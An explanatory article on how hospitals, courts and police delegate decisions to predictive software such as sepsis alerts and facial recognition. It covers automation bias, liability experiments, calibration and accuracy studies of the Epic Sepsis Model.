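# Delegating Decisions to Predictive Systems in Health and Security, and the Role of Institutional Trust

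## What is delegated, and the terms needed to judge it

A predictive system is software that turns recorded data about a person or case into a score, category or match. Hospitals, insurers, courts, police forces, border agencies and armies use these systems to inform decisions about people. An institution delegates a decision when the system's output determines all or part of it, whether by rule, default or habit.

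A nurse on a hospital ward sees an alert that one of her patients may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software (the Epic Sepsis Model is a well-known American example) combines the patient's pulse, temperature and laboratory results into a score, and triggers the alert when the score passes a set level. The hospital's protocol requires the nurse to take blood and call a doctor, who decides whether to start antibiotics. If the doctor starts them, the patient may get early treatment for sepsis or drugs for an infection he does not have.

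A police officer interviews a woman who has reported her former partner for violence and enters her answers in a standard form. Software such as Spain's VioGén then returns a risk level, and each level has its own protective measures. The officer accepts the level or changes it. Depending on the final level, the woman may get regular patrols past her home or a telephone number to call.

### From recorded data to an effect on a person

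Both cases follow the same sequence: recorded data, a score, a threshold, a default action, a human decision, and an effect on somebody. People make choices at every step, many of them long before the nurse or the officer sees anything, but public argument tends to focus on the score.

The sepsis score can reflect only what staff measured and entered, and the police score only what the woman disclosed and what earlier officers wrote down. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes how such records can mislead. If police stop people with an immigrant background more often than others, their files will over-represent that group, and software trained on them will reproduce the pattern. Developers must also decide what the score predicts, known as the target variable. "Sepsis" could mean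 a doctor's diagnosis, a billing code or a combination of test results. "Further violence" could mean a new police report, which would leave out assaults that victims don't report.

The way software computes a score varies considerably between fields. Most criminal risk tools are simple weighted checklists. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts consult before deciding on pretrial release, adds up points for nine factors, including age at arrest and earlier failures to appear in court, and the total can be worked out by hand. Software that reads images, such as faces or X-rays, generally uses neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions whose weights a computer adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. In police face matching, according to The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, the software represents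 a face as numbers and measures how similar they are to the numbers for known faces. An officer can see which answer raised a checklist score, but the reasons for a neural network's score are harder to trace.

A score becomes an alert only once somebody has set a threshold. In 2024, the National Physical Laboratory tested the face search on the Police National Database, which holds records shared by UK forces. At the setting police were using, the algorithm would return more false matches for some demographic groups than for others. Raising the threshold reduced false matches, but it also reduced successful ones. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026), drawing on an official inspection, reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables of the change in November 2024, then lowered the threshold again later that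 month after feedback from operational police, in effect accepting more false matches in order to miss fewer true ones.

The default action is what happens if nobody intervenes, such as a blood test or a patrol. A person then makes a decision, and somebody lives with the result. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, at his home in Southampton after Thames Valley Police's software wrongly matched him to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. He said he had never been to the city, according to the New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026).

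### Four degrees of delegation

At the weakest degree of delegation, the system's output is advice. The professional weighs it with everything else, and nothing happens unless he or she acts. A readmission risk displayed in a patient's record is one example. Live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people, also works this way on paper. According to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), when the system finds a potential match, a police officer decides whether to engage with the person.

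Letting software order a queue delegates more than it may seem to. A human still judges each case, but the software determines which case comes up first, and a patient whose bleed it missed may wait at the bottom of the list. TechTarget's *KLAS*, which covers an industry survey of 1,742 healthcare organisations, lists stroke triage and mammography among the areas where hospitals use AI to flag urgent images. Most such software helps prioritise images and leaves the reading to clinicians. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026) reports that some British police forces are trying out chatbots that triage non-urgent online queries.

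When a system's output takes effect by default, only someone who disagrees with it has to act. A hospital can write its sepsis protocol so that the alert itself orders the blood tests and a clinician has to cancel them. In VioGén, the computed risk level stands unless the officer changes it. To override the default, the clinician or officer often has to give a written reason, and needs some willingness to answer for the decision if things go badly.

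In the most fully delegated decisions, no human looks at the individual case. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and issues a result without a clinician interpreting the image. Traffic enforcement is an example from security. *Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025), a Leiden doctoral thesis on why people obey computers, notes that authorities process fines automatically or semi-automatically on a large scale. People still design such systems, set the rules and may hear appeals, but the software decides each driver's case.

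A system's official degree of delegation can differ from the way people use it. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that many risks are similar for fully and partly automated decisions, and quotes Wagner and colleagues on officials who "rubber stamp" a prepared decision, "not having the time, context or skills" to make an adequate one themselves. One example is retrospective facial recognition, which police use after a crime. An investigator sends an image to a trained operator, and the software compares it with custody photographs and returns a list of potential matches, as the government guide *Police use of facial recognition* describes. Officially the list is advice, but some officers have treated it as something close to a decision. The police inspectorate for England and Wales, in HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, found that some less experienced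 investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a potential match through further enquiries. Inspectors also found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate action, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

### How widely hospitals and police use them

The best official figures for American hospitals come from a federal health IT survey, reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals used predictive AI integrated with their electronic health records, up from 66% in 2023. About nine in ten of these hospitals used it to predict inpatients' health trajectories or risks. Administrative uses grew fastest, with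 billing rising from 36% to 61% of hospitals using predictive AI and scheduling from 51% to 67%. Adoption was 86% among hospitals in multi-hospital systems and 37% among independent ones.

Only 51% of hospitals answered the survey in 2024, though the researchers weighted the replies to compensate, and these figures exclude respondents who did not know. The survey also counts hospitals, so one that runs a single model counts the same as one that runs fifty, and the results cannot show how many decisions the scores affect.

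British figures count individual face searches. The Home Office put retrospective searches on the Police National Database at over 25,000 a month in December 2025. Biometric Update, reporting on a later inspection, gives more than 300,000 search requests a year, which is consistent with that figure. Use varies widely between forces, and several made fewer than a thousand requests in the year to March 2026. Ten forces in England and Wales had used live facial recognition by the time of the Home Office's consultation, and The Conversation put the number at thirteen in February 2026. The government plans to increase the number of camera vans from ten to fifty.

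The number of searches is a poor measure of how much police work depends on them. Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective who founded a unit of officers with exceptional memory for faces, obtained figures for the year to March 2025 under freedom of information law. The New Statesman reports that, of the 10,431 suspects the force identified from images, software identified 2,126 and people recognised the other 80%. Neville is a critic of the technology and has an interest in defending the unit he founded, but his figures are a useful check on the search totals.

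Other predictive tools in British policing are harder to count because each force largely decides what to buy and try. According to Computer Weekly, the Home Office's January 2026 plans include a registry of the AI that UK police deploy, which would also list the steps forces took to check that each tool was reliable.

### Terms for how good a prediction is

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis score on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 will develop sepsis. The software raises an alert for 40 of the 50, so its sensitivity, the share of people with the outcome whom it flags, is 80%. It correctly raises no alert for 855 of the 950 patients who will not develop sepsis, so its specificity, the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag, is 90%. That specificity still leaves 95 false alerts. The nurse therefore sees 135 alerts, of which 40 are correct. This share, about 30%, is the positive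 predictive value (PPV).

PPV depends heavily on how common the outcome is. If the same software is run on 1,000 patients of whom only five will develop sepsis, it produces four correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Its PPV is then roughly 4%, though its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Wanted people in a crowd are rarer still. The Conversation reports that the leading algorithms in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology miss fewer than 1% of the people they should find, with false positives held at 0.3%. If a street camera worked at those rates and scanned 10,000 people, ten of them on the watchlist, it would flag about ten wanted people and about thirty others. Real results may be better or worse, because police choose their own thresholds and street conditions differ from test conditions. An officer needs to know the chance that a flagged person is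 on the watchlist, which in this example is about one in four and cannot be worked out from the false-positive rate alone.

Moving the threshold trades these quantities against each other. A lower one catches more true cases and raises more false alarms.

Two further terms describe the score itself, before anyone sets a threshold. Discrimination is how well the scores rank people who will have the outcome above those who will not. Statisticians usually measure it by the AUC, short for area under the curve: pick at random one patient who will develop sepsis and one who will not, and the AUC is the chance that the patient heading for sepsis has the higher score. A value of 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect ranking. The word has no moral charge here. (Lawyers use it differently, and Zuiderveen Borgesius keeps "discrimination" for the objectionable kind and writes "differentiation" for the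 neutral one.)

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the predicted event happens. In a well-calibrated system, about 20 of every 100 women given a 20% risk of further violence will suffer it. Good ranking does not guarantee this. Halving every probability in such a system leaves the order of the cases, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but every woman's stated risk is then half what it should be. That may not matter much for ordering a queue, but it matters a great deal where a police force grants protection only above a stated level of risk.

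### Reliance and trust

A person relies on a prediction by acting on it, whereas trust is an attitude. Weggemans describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions in the expectation that they will turn out well, and he collects cases in which people followed a computer without trusting it. In one, a cycling tourist followed his phone's directions into a motorway tunnel in Amsterdam, though he told a television reporter that he had seen the red signs and thought he was not allowed in. A doctor may also trust a sepsis score but ignore its alert because three other patients need her. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing whether people rely on a system.

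An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation, and whether it is a good one depends on whether the system was right. Overreliance is following a wrong prediction, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. If clinicians on a ward dismiss nine alerts in ten, that rate alone does not show whether the clinicians are careless or the alerts are useless.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over contrary evidence, and it produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when an officer arrests a man the software matched even though he has a sound alibi. An error of omission is missing something the software did not flag, as when no alert has come and a nurse therefore pays less attention to a patient who is plainly getting worse. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives a common short definition, the tendency to believe computers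 or follow their advice, which fits commission better than omission. Omissions are harder to find afterwards because a missing alert leaves no entry to review.

What people trust also varies. A nurse may trust the sepsis score because she has seen its alerts prove right. Often she has too little experience with the score to judge it, and she instead trusts the institutions behind it, the hospital that chose the software and the company that built it. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI had some from the developer of their electronic records. Whether the nurse's trust in these institutions is well placed depends on checks she does not see. In 2024, 82% of these hospitals said they had evaluated at least some models for accuracy, but only 71% had evaluated all or most of them for accuracy, and 57% had done so for bias.

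Patients and suspects seldom deal directly with the software, so they place their trust in the hospital or police force that uses it. *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which nearly half of US adults did not know whether AI had played a part in their care. In England and Wales, only about 10% of people feel confident that they know a lot about how and when police use facial recognition, according to The Conversation, while Home Office research found that two in three support police use of it. This support is conditional. In *Facial recognition in policing*, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, describes its research finding that people want the technology to be accurate, unbiased and respectful of privacy.

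An institution's trustworthiness, meaning whether it deserves to be depended on, is distinct from people's willingness to depend on it. National rules require British police forces to audit 1% of their retrospective face-search records. According to National Police Chiefs' Council figures cited by LBC, seven forces in England and Wales had appointed no auditor, and 22 had sent in an incomplete return or none.

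## Why professionals defer to a prediction

A nurse may follow a sepsis alert because she is too busy to question it. She may believe, perhaps correctly, that the score is better than her own guess. She may fear blame if she ignores the alert and the patient dies, or her hospital's protocol may make agreeing the easiest option. Several of these reasons can apply at once, but they call for different remedies. For example, a course on the limits of software will do little for a nurse who lacks the time to question an alert because she has eleven other patients.

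### Attention and trust

Much of the psychological research on deference to automation comes from aircraft, ships and factories. Lee and See's review of research on how people use automated equipment, *Trust in automation* (2004), recounts the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

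Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute such failures to divided attention. Complacency, or poor monitoring of an automated system, occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. If this is the main cause of deference, a nurse with twelve patients should miss more of the software's mistakes than a nurse with two, and reliable systems should get less monitoring than unreliable ones. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians who rarely see an error may grow less vigilant and miss the few that occur. It also notes that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce mental effort, and that clinicians may review its output less carefully to get that benefit.

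Experience seems to offer little protection against complacency. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes it as partly learned carelessness, to which experts are as prone as amateurs. The paper cites a 2023 experiment in which misleading AI output contributed to clinicians' errors, yet the clinicians denied that it had misled them. People who don't notice that they are deferring can't easily correct it by trying to be more careful.

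Lee and See put more weight on trust, which guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully. Trust causes problems when it doesn't match what the system can do. (Lee and See call this match "calibration", which is different from the calibration of probabilities.) A doctor may trust a poor sepsis score too much or a good one too little. She may also trust the good and the poor score about equally, which Lee and See call low resolution. Or her trust may lack specificity, as when she has seen software find brain bleeds reliably and assumes that it finds fractures equally well.

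If professionals defer to a system because they trust it, showing them its record of errors should change what they do. The same information will have little effect on a crowded ward if they defer because their attention is limited. Both explanations are consistent with Lee and See's account, in which trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it.

Another explanation, which Weggemans proposes in his thesis on security professionals, is that people can come to treat a computer as an authority, so that its output replaces their own search for information. That would help explain why the cyclist rode into a motorway tunnel past signs he had read. It also implies that some officers will follow a wrong match even when they have plenty of time and the evidence against it is in front of them.

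### When following the score is reasonable

Deference is often sensible. Janhonen and colleagues worry about overreliance, but they also cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 controlled trials in which computerised decision support improved both care processes and patient outcomes. The weight a professional should give a score depends on how good the score is and how much of the evidence behind it she already has.

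Suppose 10% of patients like the one in front of a doctor have sepsis, which is odds of 1 to 9. Her examination findings multiply the odds by 4, giving 4 to 9, or a risk of 31%. She then sees a software alert, which on its own would also multiply the odds by 4. If the alert is based on evidence independent of hers, the odds rise to 16 to 9 and the risk to 64%. But if the same fever and rapid pulse she has just noticed triggered the alert, it adds no new information and the risk is still 31%. A doctor who treats the alert as independent evidence in that case will think the risk is about twice as high as it is.

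A doctor can count the same evidence twice even with an excellent tool. Most real cases fall between the two figures. The software may have used a laboratory result that the doctor hasn't seen, and she may have noticed that the patient seems confused, which nobody has recorded. To combine the score with her own judgement properly, she has to know what went into it, and often she can't find out. Janhonen and colleagues describe discharge-planning tools that don't show clinicians which data contributed to a recommendation. AHRQ also notes that clinicians may scrutinise an output less thoroughly when it confirms what they already suspect, which is when double counting is most likely.

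The same arithmetic applies when the doctor and the software disagree. If her independent evidence divides the odds by 4 and the software's multiplies them by 4, the risk returns to 10%, and she has no reason to disregard either. She should adopt the software's figure unchanged only when it already accounts for everything she knows, and does so better than she would. Rational deference should therefore be stronger among people who see only the file, such as an insurer's reviewer, than among those who have met the patient.

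### What a check is worth

Checking a prediction takes time, and the benefit depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose a tool errs in 2% of cases, a check catches half of the errors, and each missed error causes a loss of 100 units. A check then prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1 unit. If the time it takes is worth more than that, the clinician does better to skip it. If the tool erred in 10% of cases, the same check would prevent an average loss of 5 units. Even attentive professionals therefore check more accurate tools less.

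A more accurate tool can let more errors reach patients if it leads clinicians to stop checking its output. Suppose a check takes time worth 2 units and catches half of the tool's errors, and each error that reaches a patient does 100 units of harm. When the tool errs in 5% of cases, a check prevents 2.5 units of harm on average, so clinicians check, and 25 errors per 1,000 patients get through. If the hospital then buys a tool that errs in 3% of cases, a check prevents only 1.5 units of harm, so clinicians stop checking, and 30 errors per 1,000 patients get through. The total loss per 1,000 patients still falls from 4,500 units to 3,000 because the hospital saves the time spent on checks, but five more errors reach patients.

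An average error rate can also hide the cases where a check is worthwhile. If half of the 2% tool's mistakes fall on one tenth of patients, the error rate in that group is 10%, and checking them is worth 5 units each. A clinician can use this only if she knows who those patients are. AHRQ raises the slower problem of skill loss. A radiologist who always reads with AI may become worse at reading without it. If her checks come to catch a quarter of errors instead of half, each is worth half as much, so she has even less reason to check.

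The person who decides whether to check a prediction seldom suffers the full consequences of an error. Weggemans describes a financial adviser whom police violently arrested after face recognition software identified him as a bank robber. A human operator noticed only later that the man's height and a mole did not match the suspect. Investigators could have made that comparison with very little effort. The man lost his job and access to his children, and became homeless.

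Employers can change these incentives through their choice of who has the final say. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that gives authority over a decision to either an employee or an AI. The AI's choices fit the organisation's aims more closely, but the organisation also needs to motivate the employee to work out what each option is worth. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) warns that people who rely on the AI may stop paying attention. In the model, an organisation that wants the employee's effort is more likely to leave the decision with the employee, to spend less on making the AI reliable, and even to adopt an AI that may be biased. This result is theoretical, and it would be hard to defend a deliberately less reliable sepsis score to the patients it missed. But it shows that organisations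 can't decide who should have authority on accuracy alone, because the choice also affects how hard people work.

### Blame and liability

Professionals also consider what will happen to them if a decision turns out badly. Suppose a doctor's penalty for a mistake is 100 units if she followed the software and 150 if she overruled it, because overruling looks worse afterwards. To minimize her expected penalty, she should overrule the software only when she is at least 60% sure that it is wrong. If the penalties were equal, 50% would be enough. Several experiments have tested whether potential jurors judge the two mistakes differently.

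Some legal scholars expected doctors to have the opposite worry, that accepting unusual advice from a computer might expose them to a lawsuit, because malpractice law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on a sample of about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or a dose five times as high, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

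*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment, run in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' ratings matter because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion is often decisive. The table gives the average ratings.

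| AI advice and doctor's response | Dose given | Tobia and colleagues: US adults | Tacconelli and colleagues: US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

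(The 2026 article prints 60.07 for the physicians' third rating, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

In the 2020 sample, doctors who had the AI's support were rated 1.22 points higher than doctors who gave the same dose without it, whichever dose that was. Giving the standard dose raised a doctor's rating by only 0.68 points. So a doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose got no protection from doing so, and was rated slightly lower than one who accepted the advice.

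Tacconelli and colleagues found the same order among Americans three years later and describe the result as a replication, but the advantage of having the AI's support was much smaller, at 0.42 points. The wording of the question had changed slightly, so the drop may not reflect a change in public opinion. They also report that participants judged accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as equivalent. Their test counted differences of up to half a standard deviation as equivalent. That is roughly 0.8 points here, which is larger than the main effect, so the word "equivalent" overstates the result. German physicians rated every decision more leniently than the lay samples did. They gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice and saw little difference between accepting standard and nonstandard advice.

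Radiology gives a simpler test, since the question is whether a doctor missed something that was there. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which lay participants decided whether a radiologist was liable for overlooking an abnormality, such as a brain bleed. Researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the case. One left AI out, and the others varied whether the AI had detected the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rates. Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed. They were more lenient when they knew the error rates, presumably because a juror who knows that many flags are false can see why a radiologist might dismiss one.

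Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a later study in which the same team varied the radiologist's routine. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if he or she had read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it both before and after. Reading the scan first also lets the radiologist form an opinion without the software's influence, though it takes up some of the time the software might have saved. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, described the incentive: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects radiologists to agree with AI too often as a result, which leaves patients with unnecessary scans and tests.

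If fear of liability drives deference, doctors would probably follow a flag more readily than an all-clear, because a missed bleed is more likely to end in court than a needless scan. The juror experiments don't show whether doctors behave this way. Participants judged fictional doctors without hearing rival expert witnesses, and every story involved a harmed patient, so the ratings don't account for how often following the advice would have prevented the harm. Most malpractice claims also settle before a jury hears them. Tacconelli and colleagues suggest that juries' views reach doctors indirectly, through insurers, professional guidance and hospital policy.

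### Pressure from the institution

Hospitals and police forces can lead staff to defer to software without changing what they believe about it, for example by requiring a form for each override. The doctor who already needs to be 60% sure before she overrules the system would need to be 68% sure if writing and defending her reasons added a burden of another 20 units. The form may still be worth having, since it makes people think and leaves a record of where the tool fails, but it also prevents some correct overrides. A default has a similar effect, because agreeing requires no action.

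Productivity targets also push professionals to defer. Janhonen and colleagues argue that vendors sell tools as decision support, but that clinicians, who are under pressure to be productive, use them as a substitute for deciding. They also argue that a clinician's approval is a formality if the system is too complex for anyone to assess the reasons for its output in the time available. If an employer sets a radiologist's quota on the assumption that software has halved her reading time, she will miss the quota by reading every scan as she used to.

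Approval by a regulator or an employer gives a nurse some evidence that a tool works, but not that it is right about a particular patient. Tobia and colleagues told participants that their fictional system had all the relevant approvals, and Tacconelli and colleagues presented theirs as the hospital's default. Neither experiment included an unapproved tool, so the results don't show how much of the protection came from the approval and how much from the advice.

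Officials can face the same pressure from an ordinary database entry that predicts nothing but has official standing. Weggemans recounts the case of Aleksandr Dolmatov, a Russian activist who sought asylum in the Netherlands in 2012. A government computer system mistakenly listed him and some 300 other people as ready for deportation. The authorities wrongly put him in a detention centre, and he killed himself in his cell.

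If institutional pressure is the main cause, equally busy staff at two hospitals with the same software should defer at different rates when the hospitals' forms and defaults differ. A hospital could then reduce deference by rewriting a protocol, without retraining anybody.

### Aversion and appreciation

People also reject good advice from machines. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency algorithm aversion in 2015. They found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

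Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. Their participants gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters, though, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. The two findings are compatible because Logg and her colleagues mostly studied people who had not seen the algorithm fail, whereas a visible failure was central to the earlier experiments. A professional may therefore rely too much on a new system at first and too little after one bad case.

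Some loss of confidence after an error is reasonable. Suppose a doctor thinks a new tool has a 10% chance of being poor, with an error rate of 10%, and otherwise expects an error rate of 2%. A poor tool is five times as likely to make an error, so after one error her estimate of the chance that the tool is poor should rise from 10% to 36%. Each correct result should then lower that estimate slightly, and about nineteen would return it to 10%. Her loss of confidence becomes a mistake when she remembers the error but ignores the correct results, or forgets that her own judgement may fail more often than the tool.

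A nurse can learn only from the errors she sees. When a sepsis score raises a false alert, normal test results reveal the error within hours, but the cases it misses often go unnoticed. She may therefore dismiss alerts too readily and still feel reassured when no alert appears.

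## How accurate and well calibrated the predictions are

A nurse who learns of only some of a score's errors can't work out from experience how accurate it is. Measuring accuracy requires comparing many past scores with what then happened to the people scored. Researchers have done this for hospital alerts, court checklists, police risk scores and street cameras, and the results depend heavily on what they chose to count.

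### Measuring calibration

A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value s, the people who receive that value have the outcome at exactly that rate:

P(outcome | score = s) = s

Suppose software predicts a 20% risk of sepsis for each of 1,000 patients, and 120 of them develop it. With perfect calibration, 200 would have, so the software overstated their risk by 8 percentage points. A doctor who treats everyone above 15% would give antibiotics to all 1,000, even though their true risk of 12% is below her threshold.

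By setting her cut-off for treatment at 15%, she in effect judges a missed case to be about 5.7 times (85/15) as bad as a needless treatment. Among these patients, 880 treatments are needless and 120 are useful, a ratio of 7.3 to 1, which is more needless treatments per useful one than she was willing to accept.

Expected calibration error summarises such gaps in one number. Researchers sort people into groups with similar scores, take the difference between the predicted and observed rates in each group, and average the differences, weighting each by the group's share of all the people scored:

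Expected calibration error = Σ (n / N) × |predicted rate − observed rate|

Here n is the number of people in a group and N the total. Suppose the hospital has another 9,000 patients, all scored at 2%, of whom 180 fall ill. Their gap is zero, so the overall error is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.8 percentage points. This small average hides the fact that all of the error falls on the patients whose treatment depends on the score. Averages like this should therefore be reported with a plot of the gap in each group.

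Software can also be well calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat. Of the 10,000 patients, 300 fall ill, so software that gave everyone a score of 3% would have a calibration error of zero. Its AUC would be 0.5, because its scores would not distinguish the patients who fall ill from the rest.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model used a form of logistic regression to convert a weighted sum of a patient's data into a risk of sepsis. In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published an outside test of the model on hospital inpatients. At the usual alert threshold, it missed about two in three sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%), and about seven in eight of its alerts were false (a positive predictive value of 12%).

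Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, cite those figures and report worse ones from two public emergency departments in Houston. Of 145,885 visits in 2023, 7,183 set off an alert, and in 550 of these the patient developed sepsis within six hours, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 7.6%. Sensitivity was 14.7%. Counting sepsis at any point in the hospital stay raises the PPV to 31.4%. However, in half of the patients who had both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

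One likely reason for late alerts is that the first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so the score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. Epic's second version, released in 2022, addressed this. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can retune it using data from their own past patients. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

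The largest test of the new version is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It covers 227,091 hospital encounters (emergency visits or admissions) at four American health systems, all of which had retuned the model. About 3.3% of the encounters involved sepsis. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the cutoff score at each site that would catch 60% of sepsis cases, then counted the false alarms.

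| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis incidence in the test | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

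Michigan's PPV can be calculated from its other figures. Of 10,000 encounters, 410 would involve sepsis, and a sensitivity of 60% means that 246 of these would set off an alert. Of the 9,590 encounters without sepsis, a specificity of 83% means that 17%, or about 1,630, would also set off an alert. So 246 of about 1,876 alerts would be correct, which is 13%. If Michigan had MetroHealth's specificity of 96%, it would have about 384 false alerts instead of 1,630, and its PPV would be 39%.

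The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but its alerts there were right less often than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common. A high AUC therefore doesn't mean that most alerts will be right. Hospitals also can't safely copy each other's thresholds. Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases, and Michigan's threshold of 14 would give Emory more false alarms.

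The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises that scores from the first hour are unreliable until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis by then. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. None of those patients had a usable score in time, and if they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases (0.60 × 0.70).

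Even so, the new version is clearly better than the old one, which ran in the background on the same patients. The old version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 and, at the same sensitivity, PPVs between 7% and 14%. The new version's correct alerts typically came before doctors had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, by a median of 1.4 hours at Emory and 7.1 hours at Michigan. The model did best at sites where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, which suggests that it is less accurate for infections that develop later in a complicated stay.

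The table counts each encounter once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers judged each score separately, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 high scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for several hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make any particular alert more accurate.

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show that the second version looks much more accurate when judged once per hospitalisation than when each score is judged separately. They used data from 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston, where the model was running without showing its scores to staff. The AUC was 0.86 per hospitalisation but 0.62 per score, and the PPV fell from 14.5% to 4%, or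 24 false alerts for each true one.

The first method overstates the model's accuracy. For a patient who develops sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours beforehand and ignores false alarms from earlier in the stay. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, but those stays are short (a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), which leaves less time for a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, so an early false alert could silence a later correct one. The AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance.

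Their result may be too pessimistic for many hospitals. They tested Epic's model before any local tuning, whereas the four retuned systems had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when judged score by score over 12 hours. They also averaged AUCs calculated separately for each hour after admission, which removes any benefit the model gets from most sepsis appearing early. But nurses deal with alerts one at a time, so the lower figures are closer to what they see.

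Both studies define sepsis partly by whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so cases that nobody treated don't count as misses. In the four-system study, alerts might also have prompted doctors to place those orders, making the alerts look more accurate than they were, though sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels.

Hospital staff could also misread the score. It runs from 0 to 100, but a score of 20 doesn't mean a 20% risk. At Michigan, encounters whose score reached 14 had on average a 13% chance of involving sepsis. At Emory, those whose score reached 37 had a 25% chance. A doctor with a 15% risk cut-off needs figures like these from her own hospital before she can apply it.

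### Pretrial and sentencing tools

Courts work with weaker predictions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, cites a 2021 review of six tools for deciding on release before trial. That review, by Desmarais and colleagues, found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73.

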